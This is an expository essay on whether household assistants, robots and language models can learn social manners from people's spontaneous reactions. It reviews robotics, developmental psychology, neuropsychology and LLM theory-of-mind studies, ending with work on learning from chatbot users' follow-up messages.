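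Ritschel and colleagues used a robot that described characters from *Alice in Wonderland* in five styles, from very introverted to very extraverted. Its reward was the change in the listener's engagement, as estimated from gesture, posture and video. To make learning quick, they described the situation using only the listener's engagement and the robot's current style, each on a five-point scale. This gave 25 situations, and with three possible actions (become more extraverted, become less so, or stay the same), the table had 75 values.

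They first tested the method on 30 simulated listeners, each of whom heard 30 descriptions and changed preference twice. The robot adapted to the listeners' tastes and recovered after each change, but it did worse as the researchers added random noise to the reactions. Apart from this noise, the simulated listeners always became more engaged when the style suited them, so the test could not show whether real people's posture reveals which style they like. The researchers then built a live version for real listeners.

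### Generalising by analogy

A table that treats every situation separately soon becomes too large for a household to fill. The poliTE project listed four factors, besides the type of action, that affect appropriateness. If each factor had just three possible values, there would be 81 situations, and with five possible behaviours in each, the table would have 405 entries. An assistant that needed ten reactions for each entry and got three reactions an evening would take almost four years to fill it.

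In the fifth of the 2008 experiments, Barraquand and Crowley therefore applied what the robot learned in one situation to similar ones, and found that this sped up learning when there were many situations. A simple way to do this is to multiply each correction by a similarity between 0 and 1. If dinner with colleagues has a similarity of 0.8 to dinner with friends, a correction of −0.5 at the friends' dinner also lowers the value for the colleagues' dinner by 0.4. Barraquand later developed a way to represent situations for such analogies, which he called "eigensituations". According to *Designing Sociable Technologies*, an experiment in a smart room showed that this representation helped a system learn polite behaviour from social interaction.

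Analogy helps only if the system judges similarity by what people care about, which is difficult. In another experiment in Akalin and Loutfi's survey, a robot called Brian reminded people to eat, go for a walk, take their medication and use the bathroom, and they answered yes or no. Most of the reminders succeeded within one or two attempts. The bathroom reminder did not, possibly because it made people uncomfortable. A designer might class the medication and bathroom reminders together as health reminders, but a system that treated them alike would wrongly apply what it learned from one to the other.

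### Distance, gaze and a robot waiter

Generalisation is much easier when behaviour varies by degrees, such as how close to stand to someone. Noriaki Mitsunaga and colleagues had a humanoid robot, Robovie-II, adjust its distance from people, how much it met their gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. Its reward was based on small signs of discomfort. Ritschel and colleagues explain that the researchers measured these by how much the person moved and how long they looked at the robot.

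The robot used a policy gradient method, which needs no table of values. It adjusts the settings θ directly:

θ ← θ + α·∇J(θ)

J(θ) is the robot's expected reward with those settings, and the gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which that reward rises fastest. In a made-up example, a robot that usually stands 100 centimetres away tries 90 and 110. If the person shows fewer signs of discomfort at 110, the robot increases its usual distance and tries again. The result at 110 is also evidence about 115, so the robot does not need to test every distance. A choice between reading a private message aloud and keeping it private has no similar points in between.

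This pilot study had twelve participants, and its results suggested that a robot could adapt to individual preferences by itself. People gave these signals without trying to teach the robot, unlike when they tapped AIBO's head. But the researchers had decided in advance which settings mattered and which movements counted as signs of discomfort, so the robot only had to learn the right values for those settings.

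*Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* compared implicit and explicit feedback. The researchers first trained a robot waiter on labels they collected from crowdworkers, which described how it should approach a customer and where it should stand. One version then adapted to the customer's facial expressions, and another to what the customer said. Each of the 21 participants met both of these versions, as well as the pre-trained robot without further learning and one that behaved at random.

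Participants rated both adaptive versions as more enjoyable and sociable than the other two, and their positioning as more appropriate. This result is more relevant to manners than the taxi or brain-signal studies because participants judged whether the robot's behavior was appropriate. It supports the claim that learning from live reactions can work better than relying on an average of other people's opinions, at least for deciding where a robot waiter should stand. However, the same 21 people supplied both the feedback and the ratings, and people may enjoy a robot that responds to them regardless of what it learns.

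*Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) looks back on the experiment and concludes that a robot with a task to do needs explicit feedback about the task as well as facial expressions. This conclusion goes further than the ratings support, since they favoured both adaptive versions. But it is plausible, because a customer may frown at the waiter's position, the wine or the bill. The researchers expected a combination of facial and spoken feedback to work better, but did not test one.

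Akalin and Loutfi also describe work by Chiang and colleagues, whose robot learned how to interrupt people who were reading. The robot had six ways of getting attention, such as waving an arm, coming closer or calling the person's name. It estimated each person's attention from their voice and the direction of their face and body. After two hours of interaction, it had learned a separate policy for each person. The reward depended on whether the person seemed to be aware of the robot, so a robot could score well and still annoy people. Two hours is also a long time to learn how to interrupt someone in a single situation.

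### Drawings that make people smile

The robots in these studies usually used one person's reactions to adjust how they treated that person. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) instead pooled the reactions of many viewers. They started with Sketch RNN, a neural network that makes simple line drawings and represents each one as a list of 128 numbers. In a pilot study, 7 people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Ratings tended to be higher when viewers' faces showed more contentment (correlation 0.58) or amusement (0.55), and lower when they showed more sadness (−0.41) or frowns of concentration (−0.58).

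The researchers then recorded the reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches of cats, crabs, rhinoceroses and other subjects. They had only 63 to 69 reactions for each kind of sketch. A second network learned to predict these reactions from a sketch's 128 numbers. A third learned to alter the numbers to improve the predicted reaction, and Sketch RNN turned the altered numbers into new drawings. In the new drawings, cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers, and rhinoceroses looked more like rhinoceroses.

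In a blind comparison, 76 people showed significantly more amusement and less sadness at the new sketches than at the original model's. Contentment and concentration also changed in the right direction, but not significantly. In another test, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches and preferred the new model's about 62 per cent of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). At most 28 of the people in either test could have helped to train the model, so the improvement carried over to new viewers.

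Credit assignment was easy here because each viewer saw one sketch at a time. But people also smiled at the idea of a machine drawing or at their own faces on the webcam feed, and one person beamed at a scribble. As they went on, viewers showed more signs of sadness and fewer of concentration. The model could still learn because the unwanted smiles were spread over good and bad sketches, much as reactions to unrelated things like fishbones should be spread over good and bad behaviour. It also didn't have to take a social situation into account, since a drawing of a cat is good or bad in much the same way for most viewers.

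### How people teach by reward

Even when people deliberately reward a machine, they do not do it as Q-learning assumes. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal showed this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), where they asked 18 people to train Sophie, a character in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning in a world with about 10,000 possible situations. People could use a mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could attach it to a particular object. The researchers told them that the rewards were feedback, and paid them according to how well Sophie eventually baked by herself.

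Many participants used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, though Sophie had done nothing with it that deserved praise. They evidently wanted her to pick it up. Q-learning credits such a reward to whatever Sophie did last. If the host smiled because she hoped an assistant was about to announce her daughter's call, the assistant could make the same mistake and credit the smile to the music it had just started.

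People were also generous, and on average 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive. Most participants praised more than they punished even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on punishment because she did not visibly respond to it. Generous rewards can keep a learner from finding better actions. For example, an assistant might earn an encouraging 0.2 for announcing messages in a loud voice. If it has never tried lighting up the phone instead, that action still has its starting value of 0, and the assistant will go on announcing messages loudly unless it explores. The smiles at machine-made scribbles suggest that spontaneous reactions may have a similar bias.

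A third difference is that people judge a learner by how it has behaved before. In 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues reported that whether trainers gave positive or negative feedback for an action depended on what the learner was currently inclined to do. Suppose the assistant used to read messages aloud at dinner and now only says that one has come. The host is relieved, and her reaction is scored +1. A few weeks later the assistant has learned to light up her phone instead, so when it announces a message aloud again, she is annoyed, and her reaction is scored −1. Q-learning averages the two scores to zero, as if announcing a message made no difference. MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative treats each reaction as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. It correctly takes the relief as evidence that an announcement is better than reading aloud, and the annoyance as evidence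 that it is worse than lighting up the phone.

People training Sophie gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to tire of giving feedback. In interviews, participants said they gave more once they realized their feedback was helping. AIBO's teacher gave less over time, and Akalin and Loutfi cite other studies in which feedback declined. The payment for Sophie's success may explain some of the difference. A dinner host isn't paid and has no score to watch, so her feedback seems more likely to fade.

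Seventeen of the 18 participants succeeded in teaching Sophie despite these mismatches. But baking a cake has a definite end, and Sophie received an automatic penalty for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. An assistant receives no such penalty for reading out a private message unless somebody programs one. Designers sometimes do program social penalties. Keizer and colleagues included them in their robot bartender's reward, for instance for turning to another customer while the first was still talking. The robot then learned how to follow a rule of manners that people had already written down.

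### Starting from a language model

Newer robots can draw on a language model's knowledge of social life instead of starting from scratch. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback using LLMs* (2026), Lee, Salim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the code for gestures that the humanoid robot Pepper makes while speaking. The model composed each gesture from commands for single joints, such as the right shoulder. The first gestures were often stiff.

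The researchers then collected ratings in five rounds, each with 50 new people who watched videos of Pepper speaking. The 50 phrases included greetings, apologies and encouragement such as "Good job, keep it up!". After each of the first four rounds, the researchers trained the model to prefer the gestures that people had rated higher, and added a summary of the feedback to its instructions. They report that the gestures became more expressive, relevant and fluid. Each round used new raters, so the improvement did not depend on pleasing the same people again. But the phrases stayed the same, and people rated the gestures without a social situation that could make one, such as a sweeping wave, inappropriate.

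This was explicit feedback from people watching a video. The robot waiter suggests a way to combine a language model with live reactions. The language model would replace the crowdworkers' labels as the starting point, and the household's reactions would adjust it. The model could also judge which situations are similar, since its training text contains far more about dinners, funerals and job interviews than a table of values does. It would still need a description of what is happening in the room.

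### New people and new situations

In physical settings, a system can tie a reaction to the right action and situation (the first half of premise 3) when it does one noticeable thing at a time and people react soon afterwards. A waiter approaching a table and a sketch on a screen both meet these conditions. None of these experiments shows that a system can do this when reactions overlap, as they do at a dinner party.

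Generalising to new people is different from generalising to new situations. The sketching model applied what it had learned to new people, as did Lindsey, a robot guide at an archaeology museum, in a different way. In *Learning on the Job* (2022), the robot estimated visitors' engagement during tours over a long deployment and learned a policy to keep it high, so it used what it had learned from earlier visitors when guiding later ones. This makes sense when people want similar things. However, engagement is a risky proxy for manners, because a guide that mocked one visitor might still hold the attention of the others.

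A household assistant can learn from the same few people every day, so it has less need to please new people. But it has to apply what it learns to new situations, and there is much less evidence that it can. The waiter learned about approaching a customer, and the gesture model learned about 50 fixed phrases. The storytelling robot had 25 situations, which differed only in the listener's engagement and the robot's own style. Barraquand and Crowley's analogy experiments addressed the problem directly, but with deliberate teaching in 2008 and with a robot dog that had two behaviours. A suitable test would be to let an assistant learn from a family's reactions at ordinary dinners, then have the family judge its behaviour at a kind of gathering new to the assistant, such as a wake in the same dining room.

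## The other abilities that learning from reactions depends on

To apply what it learned at ordinary dinners to a wake, an assistant has to understand what happened at those dinners. That takes several abilities that its learning rule, Q-learning, does not supply.

Suppose the host has accepted a job at another firm but has not yet told her business partner Tom, who is one of the guests. Her sister sends a message asking how Tom took the news, and the assistant reads it aloud. The host winces and glances at Tom, and another guest laughs nervously. A perceptive person would learn not to reveal to Tom what the host is keeping from him. An assistant that lacked one of the following abilities would learn something else.

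| Missing ability | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|
| Noticing what others attend to | It misses the glance at Tom and blames the soup, which the host had just tasted |
| Reading emotion | It takes the nervous laugh for amusement and reads out more messages |
| Theory of mind (working out what others believe, want and intend) | It learns that the host dislikes hearing from her sister, and tells Tom about the job when he asks what is in her calendar |
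| Memory of the relationship | It learns to be careful that evening, but forgets who Tom is and makes the same mistake a week later |
| Analogy | It holds back messages about the job but announces a reminder to sign the new contract |
| Monitoring its own conduct | It has not registered that it spoke aloud instead of writing to the host's phone, so it finds nothing in its own behaviour to blame |

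Credit assignment usually relies on timing to guess which action a reaction was about. An assistant that followed people's gaze could often do better, because it would have seen the host look down at her plate when she bit on the fishbone. A missing theory of mind is harder to work around. A dinner where Tom already knows about the job can look and sound exactly like one where he doesn't, so better cameras and microphones would not reveal the difference.

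### Decoding signals and inferring intentions

Barraquand came to a similar conclusion after his early experiments. He attributed the problem to machines following the code model of communication, which goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication. In this model, a sender turns a message into a signal, and a receiver with the same code turns the signal back into the message. An assistant that scores every wince as −1 works like such a receiver.

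The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson argued in *Relevance* (1986) that human communication depends mainly on inference. A speaker gives evidence of what she means and makes it obvious that she is doing so. Sperber and Wilson call this ostension. The listener infers her meaning from this evidence and from what the two of them know. If the host holds up an empty wine bottle and looks at her husband, she may mean that he should open another, that they have run out, or that Tom has had enough. The couple has no agreed code for empty bottles, so her husband infers which she means from how the evening is going.

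Children interpret gestures this way before they can say much. In experiments that Kristin Liebal and colleagues reported in 2009, two adults each did a different activity with a child, and then one of them pointed at an object. Eighteen-month-olds responded according to what they had done with that adult, which required them to remember which activity they had shared with whom. Fourteen-month-olds did this only in a simpler version of the experiment.

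Barraquand starts from the premise that a machine and the people around it must share an understanding of the situation. If a smart room dims the lights for a presentation when the people in it have stopped for coffee, they may grumble, and the room may wrongly conclude that people dislike dim lights during presentations. In *Designing Sociable Technologies*, Barraquand describes the code model as an obstacle to shared understanding. That description fits this example, because a code gives a grumble the same meaning during a presentation as during a coffee break, so the room can't use the grumble to detect that it has mistaken one for the other.

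He proposed replacing the code model with Sperber and Wilson's model. He also drew on evolutionary anthropology research on shared intentionality, people's ability to pursue a goal together while each knows that the others share it. To test his hypotheses, he asked groups of two or three people to work with a smart room and teach it how to behave during an automated meeting. He used a new method he called the "Sorceress of Oz", after the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden experimenter plays the part of the machine. *The Sorceress of Oz* presents the new method as an alternative to the "Wizard of Oz" and reports preliminary results from people who collaborated with a small robot in a smart environment.

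Barraquand concluded that the meeting experiment supported his hypotheses and that sociable technologies need a "psychological infrastructure of shared intentionality". An experiment of this kind can show that people rely on a shared understanding when they teach a room. Showing that a room that makes inferences learns better manners would require a comparison with one that only decodes signals. His later experiment with eigensituations does not isolate the contribution of inference either, because the system combined eigensituations with an inference-based model of context and a new learning method, and Barraquand credited the whole combination.

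His remedy also changes the original proposal. Sperber and Wilson's theory is about people who want to be understood, as his participants presumably did when they taught the room. A host who winces at her sister's message isn't trying to tell the assistant anything, and may be trying to hide the wince from Tom. The assistant still has to infer what caused the wince, rather than what she meant by it. This is harder in one respect, because people who want to be understood choose signals that make the inference easy.

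### A mother's face at the edge of a drop

Before they can talk, human infants can use another person's expression to decide what to do. In 1985 James Sorce and colleagues put crawling 12-month-olds on a "visual cliff", a surface with an apparent drop of 30 centimetres under safety glass. In pilot work, infants had paused at the edge and looked to their mothers, which suggested that they found a drop of this height ambiguous. In the experiment, each mother stood at the far side and silently posed an expression. When mothers looked happy, 74 per cent of the infants crossed, but none did when mothers looked fearful.

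To use the face in this way, an infant has to connect it with the drop. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment* describes further results, from a much shallower drop, that count against the simpler explanation that a frightened face makes infants reluctant to go anywhere. Only about a quarter of the infants looked at the caregiver, but those who saw a fearful expression crossed anyway. This evidence therefore comes from rather few children.

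The infants relied on their mothers' faces only when they were unsure themselves. An assistant that starts from a language model's estimate could likewise rely on the host's reactions mainly when that estimate is uncertain. The infants also looked before they acted, so they learned about the drop without crawling over it. Similarly, an assistant could announce that a message has come from the host's sister and watch the host's face before reading any of it out. However, the mothers posed their expressions to influence the infants, so this was explicit feedback. A host who doesn't know that the assistant is watching her face may give it much less information.

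### Children who correct a puppet

Preschoolers object when somebody else breaks a rule, which suggests that they take the rule to apply to everyone. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) point out that a child may follow a rule only to please adults or avoid their disapproval, but that this does not readily explain the objections.

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, carried out the first experiments on this. The first study included 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. An adult showed each child a game called "daxing", in which a player pushes a block across a board with a bat until it falls into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as an accident. A puppet called Max then said he was going to dax, but tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult presented pushing and tipping as equally good options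 and didn't name a game. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then tipped the board in the same way.

Three-year-olds protested in terms of right and wrong ("It does not go like this!") significantly more often when tipping the board was a mistake. Two-year-olds rarely used such language. But when the researchers also counted plain commands such as "Take the stick!", both age groups objected more to the mistake than to the same action in the control condition, so the children weren't just expressing a preference for pushing blocks.

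The second study tested a subtler difference. Every child now learned and played the game, and Max always built with the blocks, but beforehand he said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build. Three-year-olds protested much more when he had said he was joining the game. Two-year-olds, who played a simplified version, showed the same pattern, but only in the commands they gave. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) varied where the action took place instead of what was announced. The same familiar action was fine at one spot and a mistake at another, where the object had a special role in a game.

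A polite assistant needs this kind of sensitivity to situations. A Q-learning system could also distinguish the two cases in the second study if its description of the situation included what Max had announced. But someone would have to think of including it, whereas the children evidently understood, without being told, that Max's intention mattered. They also cared about a mistake that did not affect them. A system that learns only from reactions to its own behaviour has no basis for objecting to Max and learns nothing from watching him.

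Some of the children who kept quiet may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to protest. In warm-up tasks where Max forgot something he needed, children who held back from helping also tended to protest less later (the correlation between helping and protesting was 0.46, or 0.32 after allowing for age).

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much such protests reveal about children's early understanding of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* goes further and argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms. Daxing exists only because of its rules, whereas people ate dinner together long before there were rules about messages. On this account, children begin to acquire real norms in their first year, as a practical skill, through emotional engagement, nonverbal agreement and conversation. That would support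 the idea of learning from reactions, but children learn as participants whom the others care about, and an assistant is not such a participant.

Children also pick up norms without anyone reacting to them. Grueneisen (2019) cites several studies in which preschoolers inferred arbitrary rules from watching adults or from slight cues in how people spoke. So we can't assume that a child with good manners learned them from other people's frowns. An assistant could likewise observe how the host and her guests handle their own phones, which could save her a good deal of embarrassment.

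### People who know the norm and break it

After a brain injury, a person can still know a norm but fail to follow it. The best-known case is a man known as E.V.R., who had a successful career until a tumour damaged his ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Afterwards he made very poor decisions and had serious trouble dealing with other people. Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*, tested him on hypothetical social problems. He could think of ways to respond and foresee their consequences about as well as healthy people, but he had difficulty when he had to choose for himself in real life.

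Antonio Damasio's explanation is that bodily feelings normally warn people away from choices that have turned out badly before, and that these patients lack the warning. Most of the evidence comes from a card game. Healthy players learn to avoid packs with high wins but even higher losses, and they sweat slightly before reaching for one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad packs and don't sweat beforehand. But the game involves no other people, so it cannot show whether a lack of these feelings explains bad manners.

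*Orbitofrontal Cortex and Social Behavior* (Beer, John and colleagues, 2006) tested this more directly. The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eyes and overlaps with the ventromedial region. The participants were four men with damage to this area, four people with damage to the sides of the frontal lobes, and eight healthy people. They first rated how much personal information they would give a stranger in answer to each of 34 questions. They then talked with a stranger for about 25 minutes and were asked nine questions, such as when they had last cried in front of another person. Participants knew they could decline to answer.

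The four groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of what one should tell a stranger. But in the conversation, three judges who did not know about the brain injuries rated the orbitofrontal patients' answers as more inappropriate than those of their healthy counterparts or the other patients. The orbitofrontal patients also considered their own behavior more appropriate than the judges considered it. Everyone then watched a video of their own conversation, and the orbitofrontal patients' embarrassment rose more than other people's. Changes in their amusement, fear, anger and disgust did not differ from the others'.

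Beer and colleagues conclude that the patients had failed to monitor their behavior as it happened, and so did not feel the embarrassment that would normally have led them to correct it. This fits the results well, but each group had only four people, so the finding of no difference in knowledge is weak evidence that the patients' knowledge was intact. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask whether the video had given the patients any insight, and that some of the embarrassment may have come from seeing themselves on screen.

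Results from larger samples are less clear. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 23 healthy volunteers on interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Only the ventromedial group did worse than the healthy volunteers. A patient who can't see that a stranger looks uncomfortable may keep talking even though he knows the norm and is watching his own behaviour. In *Impaired social response reversal* (2000), Blair and Cipolotti describe an aggressive patient who had trouble recognizing angry and disgusted faces and identifying violations of social norms. They suggest he could no longer anticipate other people's anger, and that anticipating it normally restrains people from behaving badly.

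The age at which the damage occurs may matter too. Two people whose frontal lobes were injured before they were 16 months old behaved badly as adults, as E.V.R. did, but they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, which he did not. One interpretation is that E.V.R. had learned the norms before his illness and still knew them afterward, while the other two lacked something they needed to learn them. Two cases can't establish this, but they are the most direct human evidence that learning from other people's reactions requires abilities that factual knowledge can't replace.

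We therefore have to test a machine's knowledge of social norms separately from its conduct. When asked, an assistant might correctly say that it shouldn't read private messages aloud in company, but later read one out because nothing prompted it to apply that knowledge. The patients' video suggests that it could help to give the assistant a record of what it has just said, how loudly and to whom, and have it compare this record with the norms it knows. It would be even better if the assistant checked what it was about to say before speaking.

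### Misunderstanding in both directions

Barraquand writes in the longer abstract that without mutual understanding, interaction between people and machines is doomed to remain "autistic". The comparison was common at the time, and assumes that autistic people are the ones who fail to understand. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic British sociologist, argued that people who experience the world very differently find it hard to understand one another, and that non-autistic people misread autistic people as well as the other way round. He called this the "double empathy problem".

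In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, such as hearing a joke or having to wait. Non-autistic viewers then tried to work out from each reaction which event had taken place, and they did better with the non-autistic people. Yet for three of the four events, other viewers rated the autistic people's reactions as just as expressive as the non-autistic people's. The autistic people's reactions may have contained the information in a form that the viewers guessing the events did not know how to read.

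The evidence about conversation is mixed. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of it as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In a larger study of 311 people, published in 2025, Crompton and colleagues found that mixed chains did no worse. Misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people seems to depend on the task, and passing on a story may require less insight into the other person than judging how they feel about an interruption.

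An assistant that learned to interpret faces from mostly non-autistic people would probably misread an autistic host more often, even if its average accuracy looked excellent. She might then find it rude for reasons its designers never noticed. Designers also shouldn't assume that the host's own manners depend on quick, unspoken readings of other people, since some autistic people describe working out social expectations deliberately and asking when they are unsure. An assistant that did the same might suit both autistic and non-autistic hosts.

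### Whether language models have these abilities

Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported in 2025 that six language models averaged 81 per cent on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that validated the tests. The questions describe a situation in words and ask what someone feels or what would help. The assistant at the dinner table gets no such description, so someone or something first has to notice that the host has looked at Tom.

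A faux pas test comes closer to the mistake with the sister's message. In a typical story, a woman calls her friend's curtains horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. To recognize the blunder, a reader has to understand both that the friend is hurt and that the speaker didn't know. James Strachan and colleagues gave such stories to people and language models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on several other tests of theory of mind but did poorly on this one, because it often declined to say whether the speaker had known. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or hadn't, it answered correctly. A Llama 2 model seemed to beat people on the original test, but further tests suggested that it was biased towards answering that the speaker hadn't known. The original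 test can therefore underestimate or overestimate a model's ability to infer what a speaker knew.

*SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tested whether models can use what they infer about a person's state of mind to predict and judge that person's behaviour. In one of its short stories, a shopper picks up a closed can of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o correctly answered that the person was unaware of the problem in about 96 per cent of such stories. But it correctly predicted what the person would do next, such as pay for the crisps, only about half the time, and correctly judged whether the behaviour was reasonable only about 15 per cent of the time. Reminding the model of its own answer about what the person knew left both scores below 90 per cent. Both rose above 90 per cent when the researchers also prompted it to think through the person's state of mind step by step.

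This resembles the effect of the video on Beer and colleagues' patients, since in both cases something had to draw attention to knowledge that was already there. The causes may be unrelated. A person who knows that the can is closed uses this fact without effort, while a language model that answers immediately may not use it. Models that reason at length before answering should do better on such stories, because their reasoning can bring up the fact before they answer.

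In conversation, a model also has to work out which facts about the other person matter. Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish predicting what others will do from adapting to it. Many of the open models they tested predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to partners who followed very simple strategies. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) had people and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, try to persuade a programmed listener to choose a particular proposal. The model did better than people when the persuaders already knew what the listener wanted, but people's success rate was 11 percentage points higher when the persuaders had to find out. Moore and colleagues suggest that people knew to ask about the listener's preferences.

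In a 2026 follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, the models again did badly with a programmed listener whose knowledge and preferences they had to discover. But they persuaded human listeners better than people did, even when they had to discover these things. They may have used rhetoric that works on most people, without learning much about each listener. Similarly, an assistant could charm nearly everyone and still tell Tom about the job.

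Most of these results come from models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may have closed some of the gaps. Rai and colleagues found in 2026 that models predict confrontation where people expect restraint, which suggests that some gaps remained. Memory of the relationship and a record of the assistant's own conduct, however, depend mainly on what designers store and give to the model. Even a model that reasons well cannot remember Tom if it never received last month's guest list.

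### Association or understanding

On one view, social common sense is a separate skill that a system can learn by associating situations with behaviour, much as people acquire an accent. Some evidence supports this. The robot Robovie-II adjusted its distance from people without any model of what they thought of it. People often follow norms they can't explain. And the patient E.V.R. reasoned well about hypothetical social problems but handled real ones badly, so understanding is not enough for good conduct.

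The rival view is that social common sense depends on a general understanding of other minds. In a review of research on the social brain, Adolphs (2009) writes that human social cognition is distinguished by processes that let us infer other people's intentions, feelings and thoughts. The example of the sister's message supports this view. A system that can't tell whether everyone present has heard a piece of news is in the same position as the assistant that couldn't detect guests. If mentioning news usually goes well, the system will keep mentioning it even though someone occasionally winces.

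A record of who has heard what would prevent many blunders and is much simpler than a theory of mind, so a defender of association can reply that the system needs nothing more. But Tom may have been in the room when the host mentioned the job and not been listening. Or he may have heard about it from someone else and be pretending not to know, in which case the kindest thing is to let him go on pretending. To handle such cases, the record would also need to include what each person noticed, what each wants the others to believe, and what the host thinks Tom knows, which together make up a good part of a theory of mind.

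Association is therefore probably enough for norms about distance, volume and timing, where the relevant facts are visible and people's discomfort varies by degrees. Norms about secrets, teasing and tact depend on what people believe and want, so a learner needs a way to infer these. A language model can infer much of this when somebody asks it the right question. But at dinner nobody will ask whether Tom knows about the job, so the assistant has to consider that itself before it reads the message aloud.

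## How language models learn from what users say next

People often tell a language model what they dislike about a reply, whereas a dinner guest who minds hearing a private message may only wince. A user who types "shorter, please" names the fault, and the log records which reply she was answering. This makes it much easier to link a reaction to the right action. Material is also plentiful, since WildChat, a public collection, contains over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT.

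*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts such follow-up messages into types that Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues had proposed. Users rephrase a request, say the answer is wrong, explain how to correct it, ask for something it left out, or praise it. They may also repeat themselves word for word or leave.

Researchers usually call all of this implicit feedback because users didn't press a rating button. But by the definition used here, corrections and praise meant for the system are explicit, while rephrasing, repeating a question and leaving are implicit. Much of the success of learning from chat logs therefore comes from people saying what they want, so it is weaker evidence about learning from reactions not meant as feedback, such as winces.

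### Cobot and the Instagram agent

In 2000, a program called Cobot learned from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people typed gestures as well as speech. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave the program nine actions to choose from, including introducing two users, bringing up politics, remarking on how quiet the room was, and staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. Ordinary gestures such as hugs and spanks also counted as rewards and punishments, but had less weight.

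The researchers had Cobot learn each user's preferences separately and combine those of the people in the room, which limited the influence of a few enthusiastic trainers. Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. It learned the preferences of users who had clear ones, yet its average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues explain that people got bored with its actions and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. A falling reward therefore doesn't necessarily mean that behaviour is getting worse. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a later account, adds that Cobot also learned how to respond to people by observing how they treated one another.

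An agent on Instagram, the photo-sharing network, had to learn which questions strangers would answer. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, had it post questions under people's photographs to improve its ability to recognize what was in them. Its reward was

R = α·R(interaction) + (1 − α)·R(knowledge)

where R(interaction) estimates, from past questions, whether people will give an informative answer, R(knowledge) is high when the agent's image model is uncertain, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

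The agent asked 236,000 questions over eight months, and the share that received an informative answer rose from 22 to 33 per cent. When people edited its questions to make them more appealing, the share was 37 per cent. A version designed only to gain knowledge asked long, difficult questions, and the share that received an informative answer fell to 12.3 per cent. A version designed only to get answers received the most, but it settled on a few easy questions, such as what colour a shirt was, and its image model stopped improving.

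Krishna and colleagues treat the rising share of answers as a sign that the agent had learned the network's norms. The agent did learn to ask fewer "why" questions, which take more effort to answer. But people can find a question easy to answer and still think it rude. Paid workers also checked every question for offence before the agent posted it, so the experiment cannot show that strangers' reactions would have kept the agent's questions inoffensive.

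### Longer replies and angrier ones

A study of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot comes closer to testing manners. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from the chatbot and 3.1 million from users, sent between August 2022 and January 2023. They chose several proxies for a good message, such as whether the user replied, whether the reply was long, and whether it sounded joyful. For each proxy, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a message would get such a reply. The chatbot then drafted 20 messages for each turn and sent the one the classifier scored highest.

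Crowdworkers compared the new messages with the original chatbot's. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judged whether each message was controversial, unfriendly or insincere, and its judgements matched the researchers' more than 90 per cent of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the new messages won minus the percentage they lost.

| What counted as a good sign | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
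|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| The user replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% |

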